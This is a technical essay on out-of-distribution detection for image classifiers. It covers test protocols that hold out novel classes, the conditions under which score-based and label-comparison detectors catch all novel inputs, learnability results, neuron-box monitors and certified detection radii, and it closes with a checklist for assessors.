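*Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* keeps the two apart: *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) tunes its detector on one set of novel classes and tests it on another, with no class in both. It notes that earlier studies sometimes tuned on the test samples themselves, which can make the results too optimistic. (The separate scaling of scores in the driving study was a more direct leak, since it required the correct answers.)

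*Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026) points out that practitioners rarely have a test set to maximise performance on. Some researchers instead tune on artificial stand-ins, such as random noise or known images altered to confuse the network. This uses up no novel classes, but someone still has to choose how strong to make the noise or alteration.

### A protocol for the final test

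A designer can guard against these problems by planning both the search for a design and the final test in advance.

1. Write down the tolerable miss and false-alarm rates, the designs to be tried and the rule for choosing among them.
2. Divide the classes into known classes, novel classes for design and novel classes for the final test. Include final classes that closely resemble known ones.
3. Choose the design with the first two groups only, and set the threshold on held-out known images.
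4. Freeze the detector and run the final test once.
5. Repeat the whole procedure with other splits and several seeds for each. Rerun the search every time, using only that split's design classes.
6. For every final class, report the number of images, the misses and the upper limit. Show the worst class beside the average, together with the false-alarm rate.

*Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (2024) divides ImageNet classes into known classes, "negative" classes that are available during training and validation, and unknown classes that appear only in the test. Its three versions of the test differ in how closely the unknown classes resemble the known ones.

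For the digits, five splits would put each digit in the final test once, with six known digits, two design digits and two final test digits in each split. Rerunning the search for each split matters because a digit in one split's final test is a design digit in another, so the final digits would already have influenced any choice carried over from an earlier split. Since every split produces a different network, the combined result would describe the method of building detectors. A network meant for use in a vehicle needs its own final test.

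Even zero false negatives on all ten digits would leave an upper limit of 26% on the false negative rate for further classes. Handwritten letters could add up to 26 classes and are much closer in style to the digits than printed fonts are, although a few, such as O and I, are hard to tell from 0 and 1.

The miss rate measured for the worst class is also usually too high, because it is the highest of many noisy rates. Suppose a detector misses 3% of images in each of 20 classes, and the test has 30 images per class. The chance that at least one class will show a miss rate of 10% or more is 71%. Testing the worst class again on fresh images would show whether its miss rate is higher than the others. With 300 images per class, a class without a miss has an upper limit of 1% on its miss rate.

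## Conditions for catching all novel data

A detector can catch all novel data by flagging every input, so catching all of it is useful only if false alarms are also limited. We call a detector complete at level α if it flags every novel input and at most a share α of the known ones. The fully semantic detector met this standard on its own 200 novel test images, with α at 20%, but no finite test covers every novel input. A proof could cover them all, and the conditions it would need depend on how the detector decides which inputs to flag.

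### Exact conditions for scores and labels

A detector that flags inputs scoring above a threshold catches every novel input only if the threshold is below s_min, the lowest score of any novel input. It then also flags every known input that scores s_min or higher. The detector can therefore be complete at level α only if at most a fraction α of known inputs score s_min or higher.

AUROC averages over novel inputs, so it can be almost perfect even when catching all of them requires flagging most known inputs. Suppose the novelty scores of known inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Of 1,000 equally common kinds of novel input, 999 score above 2 and the last scores 0.4. The AUROC is 99.94%, but catching the last kind means flagging 60% of known inputs.

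A detector that compares labels has no threshold. With c for the classifier and r for the autoencoder, completeness at level α requires

c(x) ≠ c(r(x)) for every novel x, and

c(x) = c(r(x)) for at least a share 1 − α of known inputs.

The autoencoder's reconstruction must change the classifier's predicted class for every novel image and preserve it for nearly every known image. Neither network is trained to do this, since the classifier learns to separate the known classes and the autoencoder learns to reproduce images from them.

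### Why accurate copying defeats both detectors

If an autoencoder reconstructs every input perfectly, every reconstruction error is zero and the two labels always agree, so neither detector can distinguish novel inputs from known ones. Both detectors need an autoencoder that reconstructs known images well and all other images badly. A lower training error is evidence only that it reconstructs known images well.

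An autoencoder that is ideal for one detector can also be useless for the other, because the two detectors need it to reconstruct novel images badly in different ways. Suppose an autoencoder replaces each image with the most similar known image. Its error is zero on known images and positive on all others, so an error threshold just above zero works perfectly. But if the classifier also gives each image the label of the most similar known image, the original and the reconstruction always receive the same label, and comparing labels misses every novel input.

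Real networks fall between these extremes, but they still leave a blind zone around known images. Suppose the autoencoder stretches the distance between two images by at most a factor K. Take a known image x that it rebuilds to within a distance ε, and let g be the distance from x to the nearest image that the classifier labels differently. If a novel image y lies at a distance δ from x, its rebuilt version lies within Kδ + ε of x. Both y and its rebuilt version therefore get the label of x, and the detector misses y, whenever

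δ < g and Kδ + ε < g.

With g = 4, ε = 1 and K = 2, the detector misses every novel image within a distance of 1.5 of known data. Distance is the square root of the summed squared pixel differences, so turning two black pixels white moves an image by about 1.41. For a given K, a more accurate autoencoder (smaller ε) and a more robust classifier (larger g) both extend the range in which the detector misses novel images. A label comparison can therefore catch all novel data only if none lie within that range of known data.

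### Inputs with the same features

Many detectors score an image using only a network's features. If a known and a novel image produce the same features, they get the same score, so the detector either flags both or passes both, whatever its formula or threshold.

The four-pixel example with bars in the left or right column contains such a pair. A known left bar has the pixels (0.8, 0, 0.8, 0), and a left bar that fades towards the bottom has (1, 0, 0.6, 0). Both have the latent code (0.8, 0) and the same class scores. If the fading bar counts as novel, the confidence detector, a distance between latent codes and a label comparison all fail to detect it. The reconstruction error separates the two bars because it is computed from the original pixels. It is 0 for the known bar and 0.02 for the fading one.

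When known and novel inputs share only part of the feature space, the damage has a lower limit. Let D be the largest difference between the probabilities that a known and a novel input land in the same region of that space. Then, for every detector built on those features,

false-negative rate + false-alarm rate ≥ 1 − D.

If D is 0.7, the false-negative and false-alarm rates add up to at least 30%. Catching all novel data at a 5% false-alarm rate requires D to be at least 0.95.

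Li and colleagues estimated how much of this error real networks contain. They took four image classifiers trained on ImageNet-1K and trained a linear classifier on their features for known and novel images, labelled as such. Practical detectors don't have labelled novel images to learn from, yet even with them the linear classifier could not separate the two groups cleanly on the harder datasets. Li and colleagues treat the gap between its AUROC and 100% as irreducible. This is slightly too strong, since a curved boundary might separate features that a flat one cannot. Still, the test takes little compute, and a poor result is a serious warning that the features may not distinguish novel images from known ones.

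Features can also contain useful information that is hard for a detector to exploit. When Li and colleagues restricted a distance-based detector to the most informative feature directions, chosen using the novel images, its AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. But in one network, the directions that worked best for unseen object classes made the detector worse on textures and on photographs of plants and animals. Tuning the features for one kind of novelty may therefore make a detector worse at catching another.

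#### What training with labels discards

Classifier training only rewards features that help separate the training classes. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The training task did not require distinguishing cats from dogs, and the two overlapped heavily in the features. A distance-based detector reached an AUROC of 53.7%, barely above chance.

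Long and colleagues describe the limit geometrically. Suppose each of k known classes forms a round cloud of points, all of the same spread, with centres μ₁ to μₖ. The differences between the centres span what the researchers call the semantic difference space,

S = span(μ₁ − μ₂, …, μₖ₋₁ − μₖ),

which has at most k − 1 dimensions. They prove that, under mild training assumptions, a linear classifier ends up with zero weight on every direction outside S. Two classes whose centres differ only in those directions are then indistinguishable to it.

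With two known classes centred on (−2, 0) and (2, 0), S is the horizontal axis. A novel class centred on (2, 50) gets the same outputs as the second known class, although it lies 50 units away. A separate monitor that measured the vertical coordinate would catch it. With seven digit classes and 784-pixel images, S has at most six dimensions.

Long and colleagues also prove a version of this result for nonlinear networks. As the training loss falls towards zero, so does the upper limit on how strongly the output can respond to an irrelevant feature. The proof assumes independent inputs and a constant response within the region studied. It covers only regions where known data occur, so an irrelevant feature with a value far outside its usual range could still change the output.

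Long and colleagues use dog breeds as a practical example. ImageNet-1K has many breeds among its classes, so a classifier trained on it needs features that distinguish breeds and might detect a new one. CIFAR-10 has only a single "dog" class, so they consider it inappropriate to test a CIFAR-10 detector on unseen breeds. That is sensible for a benchmark, but a user whose application must flag unseen breeds still needs either finer labels or other features.

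*Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) connects the problem to neural collapse, which Papyan and colleagues found in deep classifiers late in training. The features of all training images in a class converge towards a single point, and the points for C classes form a regular figure with C − 1 dimensions. The paper reports that the loss of dimensions is particularly severe when all the training data come from one domain. In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang and colleagues prove that such training discards the features that distinguish that domain from others, which explains how a classifier for one type of image can accept an entirely different type. To prevent this, they keep features from a pretrained network.

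#### What training without labels discards

Dropping the labels does not solve the problem. Yang, Yu and Desell (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, consider images that consist of two independent parts, x₁ and x₂. A network trains on a task that depends only on x₁ and keeps no more information than the task needs. Its features z then contain no information about x₂,

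I(x₂; z) = 0,

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If the classes depend on x₂, no detector can use z to tell known classes from novel ones. Choosing different known classes doesn't help, because a choice based on x₂ leaves x₁ as it was. The researchers call this label blindness. For instance, a network that learns to match two crops of the same face may learn who the person is and ignore the expression.

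Partial blindness also limits a detector. For a test with equal numbers of known and novel inputs, Fano's inequality, which Yang, Yu and Desell use for this purpose, reduces to

H(e) ≥ 1 − I,

where e is the share of wrong decisions, H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e), and I is the information, in bits, that the features carry about whether an input is novel. With I = 0, half of all decisions are wrong. With 0.1 bits the error is at least 32%, and with 0.5 bits at least 11%. Making no errors takes one full bit.

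The test for this problem used three datasets, with a random quarter of the classes in each withheld as novel, and was repeated with three splits. Known and novel images could therefore be very similar, even showing the same face with a different expression. The table gives AUROC values.

| Detector | Facial expressions | Car models | Dishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence detector, trained with labels | 70.8% | 69.2% | 78.8% |
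| SimCLR, distance to the nearest training features | 52.0% | 52.5% | 61.1% |
| Diffusion model, pixel error | 55.3% | 51.6% | 52.5% |
| CLIPN, best of three scores on cars and dishes | 44.2% | 81.1% | 84.9% |

The diffusion model fills in masked parts of the image, and the detector measures the reconstruction error, so it is a more modern method similar to the naive detector. It did little better than chance on all three datasets. CLIPN builds on a network trained on captioned images. Many captions name car models and dishes, but "angry" can describe a picture of a fist as well as a face, which may be why CLIPN failed on faces.

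The theorem does not imply that every unlabelled method fails. An autoencoder is trained to rebuild the whole image, so it discards information only when compression forces it to, and that information may not matter for the classes. SimCLR did reasonably well on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where the classes look less alike. Du, Sun and Li (2024), in *When and How Does In-Distribution Label Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, find that labels can make novel classes linearly separable when their features would otherwise overlap those of similar known classes. Labelled training can therefore create the features a detector needs as well as remove them. Yang, Yu and Desell favour combining labelled and unlabelled training, which seems safer when nobody knows what the novel inputs will look like.

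### Novel data inside the accepted region

A one-dimensional example shows the difference between a bad score and an impossible task. Suppose the known inputs are numbers spread evenly over two intervals, from 0 to 4 and from 6 to 10, and a detector scores each input by its distance from their average, 5.

Novel inputs between 4.5 and 5.5 score at most 0.5, while every known input scores at least 1, so catching all the novel inputs means flagging every input. Using the distance to the nearest training example as the score solves this problem because, given enough examples, that distance is large in the gap and small in the two intervals.

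If the novel inputs are spread evenly from 3 to 5, half of them fall between 3 and 4, as do an eighth of the known inputs. An input of 3.5 could come from either group, and no score computed from the number alone can show which group it came from.

| What the detector flags | Novel inputs missed | Known inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Only the gap from 4 to 6 | 50% | 0% |
| Also the numbers from 3.6 to 4 | 30% | 5% |
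| Also the numbers from 3 to 3.6 | 0% | 12.5% |

These are the best possible trade-offs, but a designer would need to know where the novel inputs lie to find them. Catching all novel inputs is impossible for any α below 12.5%. More training data would not change this limit, but a second measurement might, if it differed between known and novel inputs that have the same value on the first.

### When detection is learnable

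Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, ask when a detector can learn its task from known data alone. They fix a family of possible situations, each with a known and a novel distribution, and a family of decision rules, such as all networks of a certain shape. If a share π of inputs is novel, a rule h has the risk

R(h) = (1 − π) R_known(h) + π R_novel(h).

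When only detection matters, R_known is the false-alarm rate and R_novel is the false-negative rate. The task is learnable if some training procedure produces rules whose risk approaches the lowest in the family of rules as the number of known examples grows, at a pace that holds for every situation considered.

Novelty detection can be learnable even when the best available rule misses some novel inputs. If that rule misses 10% of them, a procedure that reaches the same miss rate has succeeded under the definition. Learnability also does not guarantee that training finds the rule in practice.

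#### The necessary condition and overlap

Fang and colleagues prove that learning requires

min R(h) = (1 − π) min R_known(h) + π min R_novel(h)

for every π from 0 up to but not including 1. (Strictly, each minimum is a limit that rules may only approach.) In words, avoiding false alarms and avoiding misses must not conflict.

The overlapping example violates this condition. Passing everything gives no false alarms, and flagging everything gives no misses, so the right-hand side is zero. But a single rule must either flag or pass each number from 3 to 4. Flagging them all adds (1 − π)/8 to the risk and passing them all adds π/2, so the lowest risk is the smaller of the two, which is 10% at π = 0.2. The best rule passes those numbers if π is below 0.2 and flags them if it is above. The training data are the same in both cases, so no procedure can learn from them which rule to use.

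Fang and colleagues derive their impossibility results from this condition. No set of rules that offers a real choice makes detection learnable over the family of all situations. Overlap alone prevents learning whenever the set includes rules with no false alarms and rules with no misses, as in the example.

Detection can be unlearnable even when there is no overlap. This happens if every input could turn out to be novel, some rule accepts infinitely many inputs, and the rules have a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the rules can divide into two groups in every possible way. A finite VC dimension is normally enough to make ordinary classification learnable.

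#### Cases where learning succeeds

For fully connected networks, such as the digit autoencoders, Fang and colleagues show that detection without overlap is learnable by some sufficiently large network exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are 256⁷⁸⁴ possible greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, a number with 1,889 digits. The result therefore offers little practical assurance, because for a single known class it requires a set of rules that can divide those images in almost any way.

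A more useful result applies to a fixed, finite set of known distributions, such as the datasets a developer has. If the inputs are bounded, learning is possible exactly when a single rule can come arbitrarily close to the best result on both known inputs and all permitted novel distributions. The researchers call this condition compatibility. A developer cannot check it from known data, because it depends on which novel distributions are permitted.

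Detection is also learnable, with suitable rules, if novel inputs always lie more than a fixed distance from known ones. The distance to the nearest known examples then works as a score, provided the inputs are bounded and the known classes are learnable.

Fang and colleagues leave the question open for novel inputs that resemble known ones. One of their examples of this harder task is telling handwritten digits from notMNIST letters, and the naive detector missed none of the letters it was given from notMNIST. A detector can therefore succeed on a particular dataset even though the theoretical question is unresolved, but that success doesn't answer the question for other symbols.

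#### No detector beats chance against everything

The impossibility can also be shown without learning theory. A detector that flags a share α of known inputs performs at chance if it flags the same share of novel ones. This happens whenever the novel inputs follow the same distribution as the known ones. The detector can also do worse than chance, because unless it flags everything, there is a region it accepts, and it catches no novel inputs if they all come from there. No detector therefore beats chance against every possible novel distribution.

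Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath conclude in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2021) that any guarantee needs an assumption about which novel distributions matter. Fang and colleagues report that Zhang and colleagues also argue that small errors in estimating the density of known data can cause detection to fail even when known and novel data don't overlap.

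### How much data a guarantee needs

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, distinguish uniform from non-uniform learnability. Detection is uniformly learnable if a single number of training examples, fixed in advance, is enough for every situation in the family. It is non-uniformly learnable if the procedure always stops eventually, but the number of examples it needs depends on the unknown distribution and has no limit set in advance. An assessor can use a uniform result to ask whether a dataset is large enough, whereas a non-uniform result guarantees only that some dataset would be large enough.

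| Assumption about the data | Non-uniformly learnable | Uniformly learnable |
|---|---|---|
| Known and novel data do not overlap | no | no |
| A fixed gap separates them | yes | if the known data have a limited extent |
| No overlap, and one density changes smoothly | yes | if the known data have a limited extent |
| No overlap, and the known region is convex | not in two or more dimensions | not in two or more dimensions |
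| As above, and the known data have a density | yes | not in two or more dimensions |

The result in the first row is stronger than the corresponding result of Fang and colleagues because it holds for every set of rules. Garov and Chaudhuri also disprove a conjecture that finite VC dimension is enough if a perfect rule exists. Their counterexample uses rules that each accept every number from 0 to 1 except one. No matter how many known examples a learner is given, infinitely many numbers could still be the exception.

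They add that no procedure can keep its expected risk below π(1 − π) in every situation where known and novel data don't overlap. If one input in 1,000 is novel, this bound is 0.0999%. A detector that never flags anything has a risk of 0.1%, so in the worst case learning can lower the risk only slightly.

The rows with a "yes" rely on assumptions which imply that novel data lies away from the training examples. If the density of known inputs changes smoothly, it must fall to zero before the novel region begins, so any novel input must be some distance from places where known inputs are dense. Convexity means that every point between two known inputs is also known. Handwritten digits violate this assumption because the point halfway between a 0 and a 1 is a grey blend of both, which a detector relying on convexity would accept as known.

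### Guarantees under restrictions

#### A fixed gap

Garov and Chaudhuri's detectors accept an input only if no permitted novel distribution could produce it. If novel data always lie more than a distance Δ from every known input, the detector accepts any input within Δ of a training example and flags the rest. It then catches all novel data even with only a few training examples, though having so few causes false alarms.

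The number of false alarms depends on how much space the known data fill. Divide that space into N cells so small that any two points in the same cell are within Δ of each other. A known input can raise a false alarm only if its cell contains no training example. With n training examples, a cell of probability p contributes at most p(1 − p)ⁿ, which is never more than 1/(en), where e ≈ 2.718. The average false-alarm rate is therefore at most

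N / (en).

For known data between 0 and 1 and Δ = 0.1, ten cells suffice, and 400 examples keep the rate below 1%. With ten features, each between 0 and 1, the same argument requires about 10¹⁵ cells and 4 × 10¹⁶ examples. Real data fill far less of the space, so fewer examples are needed in practice. In this calculation, the required number of examples N grows with the extent of the data. If the extent is unlimited, so is N, and only a non-uniform guarantee is possible.

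Conformal calibration does the opposite, limiting false alarms but leaving misses uncontrolled. A designer can use both by first fixing Δ and then measuring the false-alarm rate on held-out known images.

The guarantee depends on a gap between known and novel inputs, and it does not cover novel inputs closer than Δ to known ones. For driving, a gap in pixel distance is implausible because the zebra-crossing scenes look almost the same. A gap may exist in a good feature space, but not between two inputs with the same features.

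#### Boxes around neuron values

Outside-the-Box, one of the monitors that Guérin and colleagues tested, defines its box by storing the smallest and largest value of each chosen neuron on known images. It can keep separate boxes for each class and check only those of the class the classifier predicts.

The construction guarantees that no image used to build a box falls outside it. If the images are new to the network, it also limits false alarms on later known inputs. With n images, the chance that the next one sets a new minimum or maximum for a given neuron is at most 2/(n + 1). For m neurons, the average false-alarm rate is therefore at most

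2m / (n + 1).

The digit classifier's last hidden layer has 128 neurons. One box built from the 12,500 held-out digits would have a limit of about 2%, while seven separate boxes, each built from about 1,790 images, would have a limit of about 14%.

Tighter boxes can be worth using despite that drawback. In the four-pixel example, the known codes are (b, 0) and (0, b), with b between 0.8 and 1. A single box around all of them spans 0 to 1 in both dimensions, so it accepts the double bar, whose code is (1, 1). Using one box per class rejects the double bar and also the faint double bar at (0.45, 0.45), which the Mahalanobis distance missed, but still accepts the fading bar at (0.8, 0).

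A box around the known activations gives no guarantee of catching novel inputs whose activations fall inside it, and in many dimensions most of the box is empty corners. For example, if the known activations fill a ball in ten dimensions, the ball takes up only 0.25% of the smallest box around it.

#### Certified detection near given points

A certificate starts from a novel input that the detector catches and proves that it also catches everything nearby. If the score changes by at most L per unit of distance, and a novel input x₀ scores above the threshold τ, then the detector flags every input closer to x₀ than

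(s(x₀) − τ) / L.

When the score is the distance between an image and its rebuilt version, L is at most 1 + K, where K is the autoencoder's stretching factor. Suppose a letter scores 8, the threshold is 5 and K is 2. The certified radius is then (8 − 5)/(1 + 2) = 1. This covers turning one black pixel white, or changing all 784 pixels by up to 0.036 each. The adjustments of 0.3 per pixel that Hein and colleagues made to noise images can add up to a distance of 8.4, far outside this radius.

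If the detector compares the label of an input with the label of its reconstruction, the certificate must guarantee that neither label changes. If the nearest label change is at distance g from x₀ and at distance g′ from the reconstruction of x₀, the certified radius is the smaller of g and g′/K.

An upper limit on the stretching factor K must be proved. A simple method is to multiply the limits of the separate layers, but this can greatly overestimate K. If each of the six weight layers in the semi-semantic autoencoder could stretch distances by up to a factor of three, this method would give a limit of 729, and the radius in the example would shrink to about 0.004.

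Such a certificate is useful against small deliberate alterations of a known threat, but it doesn't cover symbols or objects further away. Adding certificates point by point cannot cover the whole space, because a ball of radius 1 in 784 dimensions has a volume of about 10⁻⁶⁵³, while the space of all digit images has a volume of 1. Most of those images are meaningless noise, but we can't certify only the meaningful ones because nobody has a list of them.

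### A checklist for an assessor

1. Ask which novel inputs the claim covers and what false-alarm rate it allows. Reject a claim to catch "all novel data" that leaves either open.
2. Write down the condition the detector has to meet. For a score, search for the novel input with the lowest value. For a label comparison, search for novel inputs that keep their label when the autoencoder rebuilds them.
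3. Give the autoencoder novel images and look at the results. If it copies them well, neither detector can work.
4. Train a simple classifier to separate known from novel images using the detector's own features, and test it on fresh images of both. If it fails, try a more flexible one, and if that also fails, ask for different features. Adjusting the threshold will not help.
5. Ask for results on withheld classes from the same dataset, over several splits.
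6. Find the assumption behind any guarantee. If it is a gap, ask in which space the developer measured it, and look for a known and a novel input that lie closer together. One such pair refutes the assumption, but failing to find one does not prove it.
7. If the developer cites a learnability theorem, check whether it gives a number of training examples in advance, and compare that number with the size of the dataset.
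8. For a box monitor, count how many novel test images fall inside the boxes. For a certificate, translate the radius into a visible change to the image.
9. Check the false-alarm rate on fresh known images, using the exact settings for which the developer claims completeness.
10. List the novel inputs that remain uncovered, and require another safeguard for them that does not rely on the same features.
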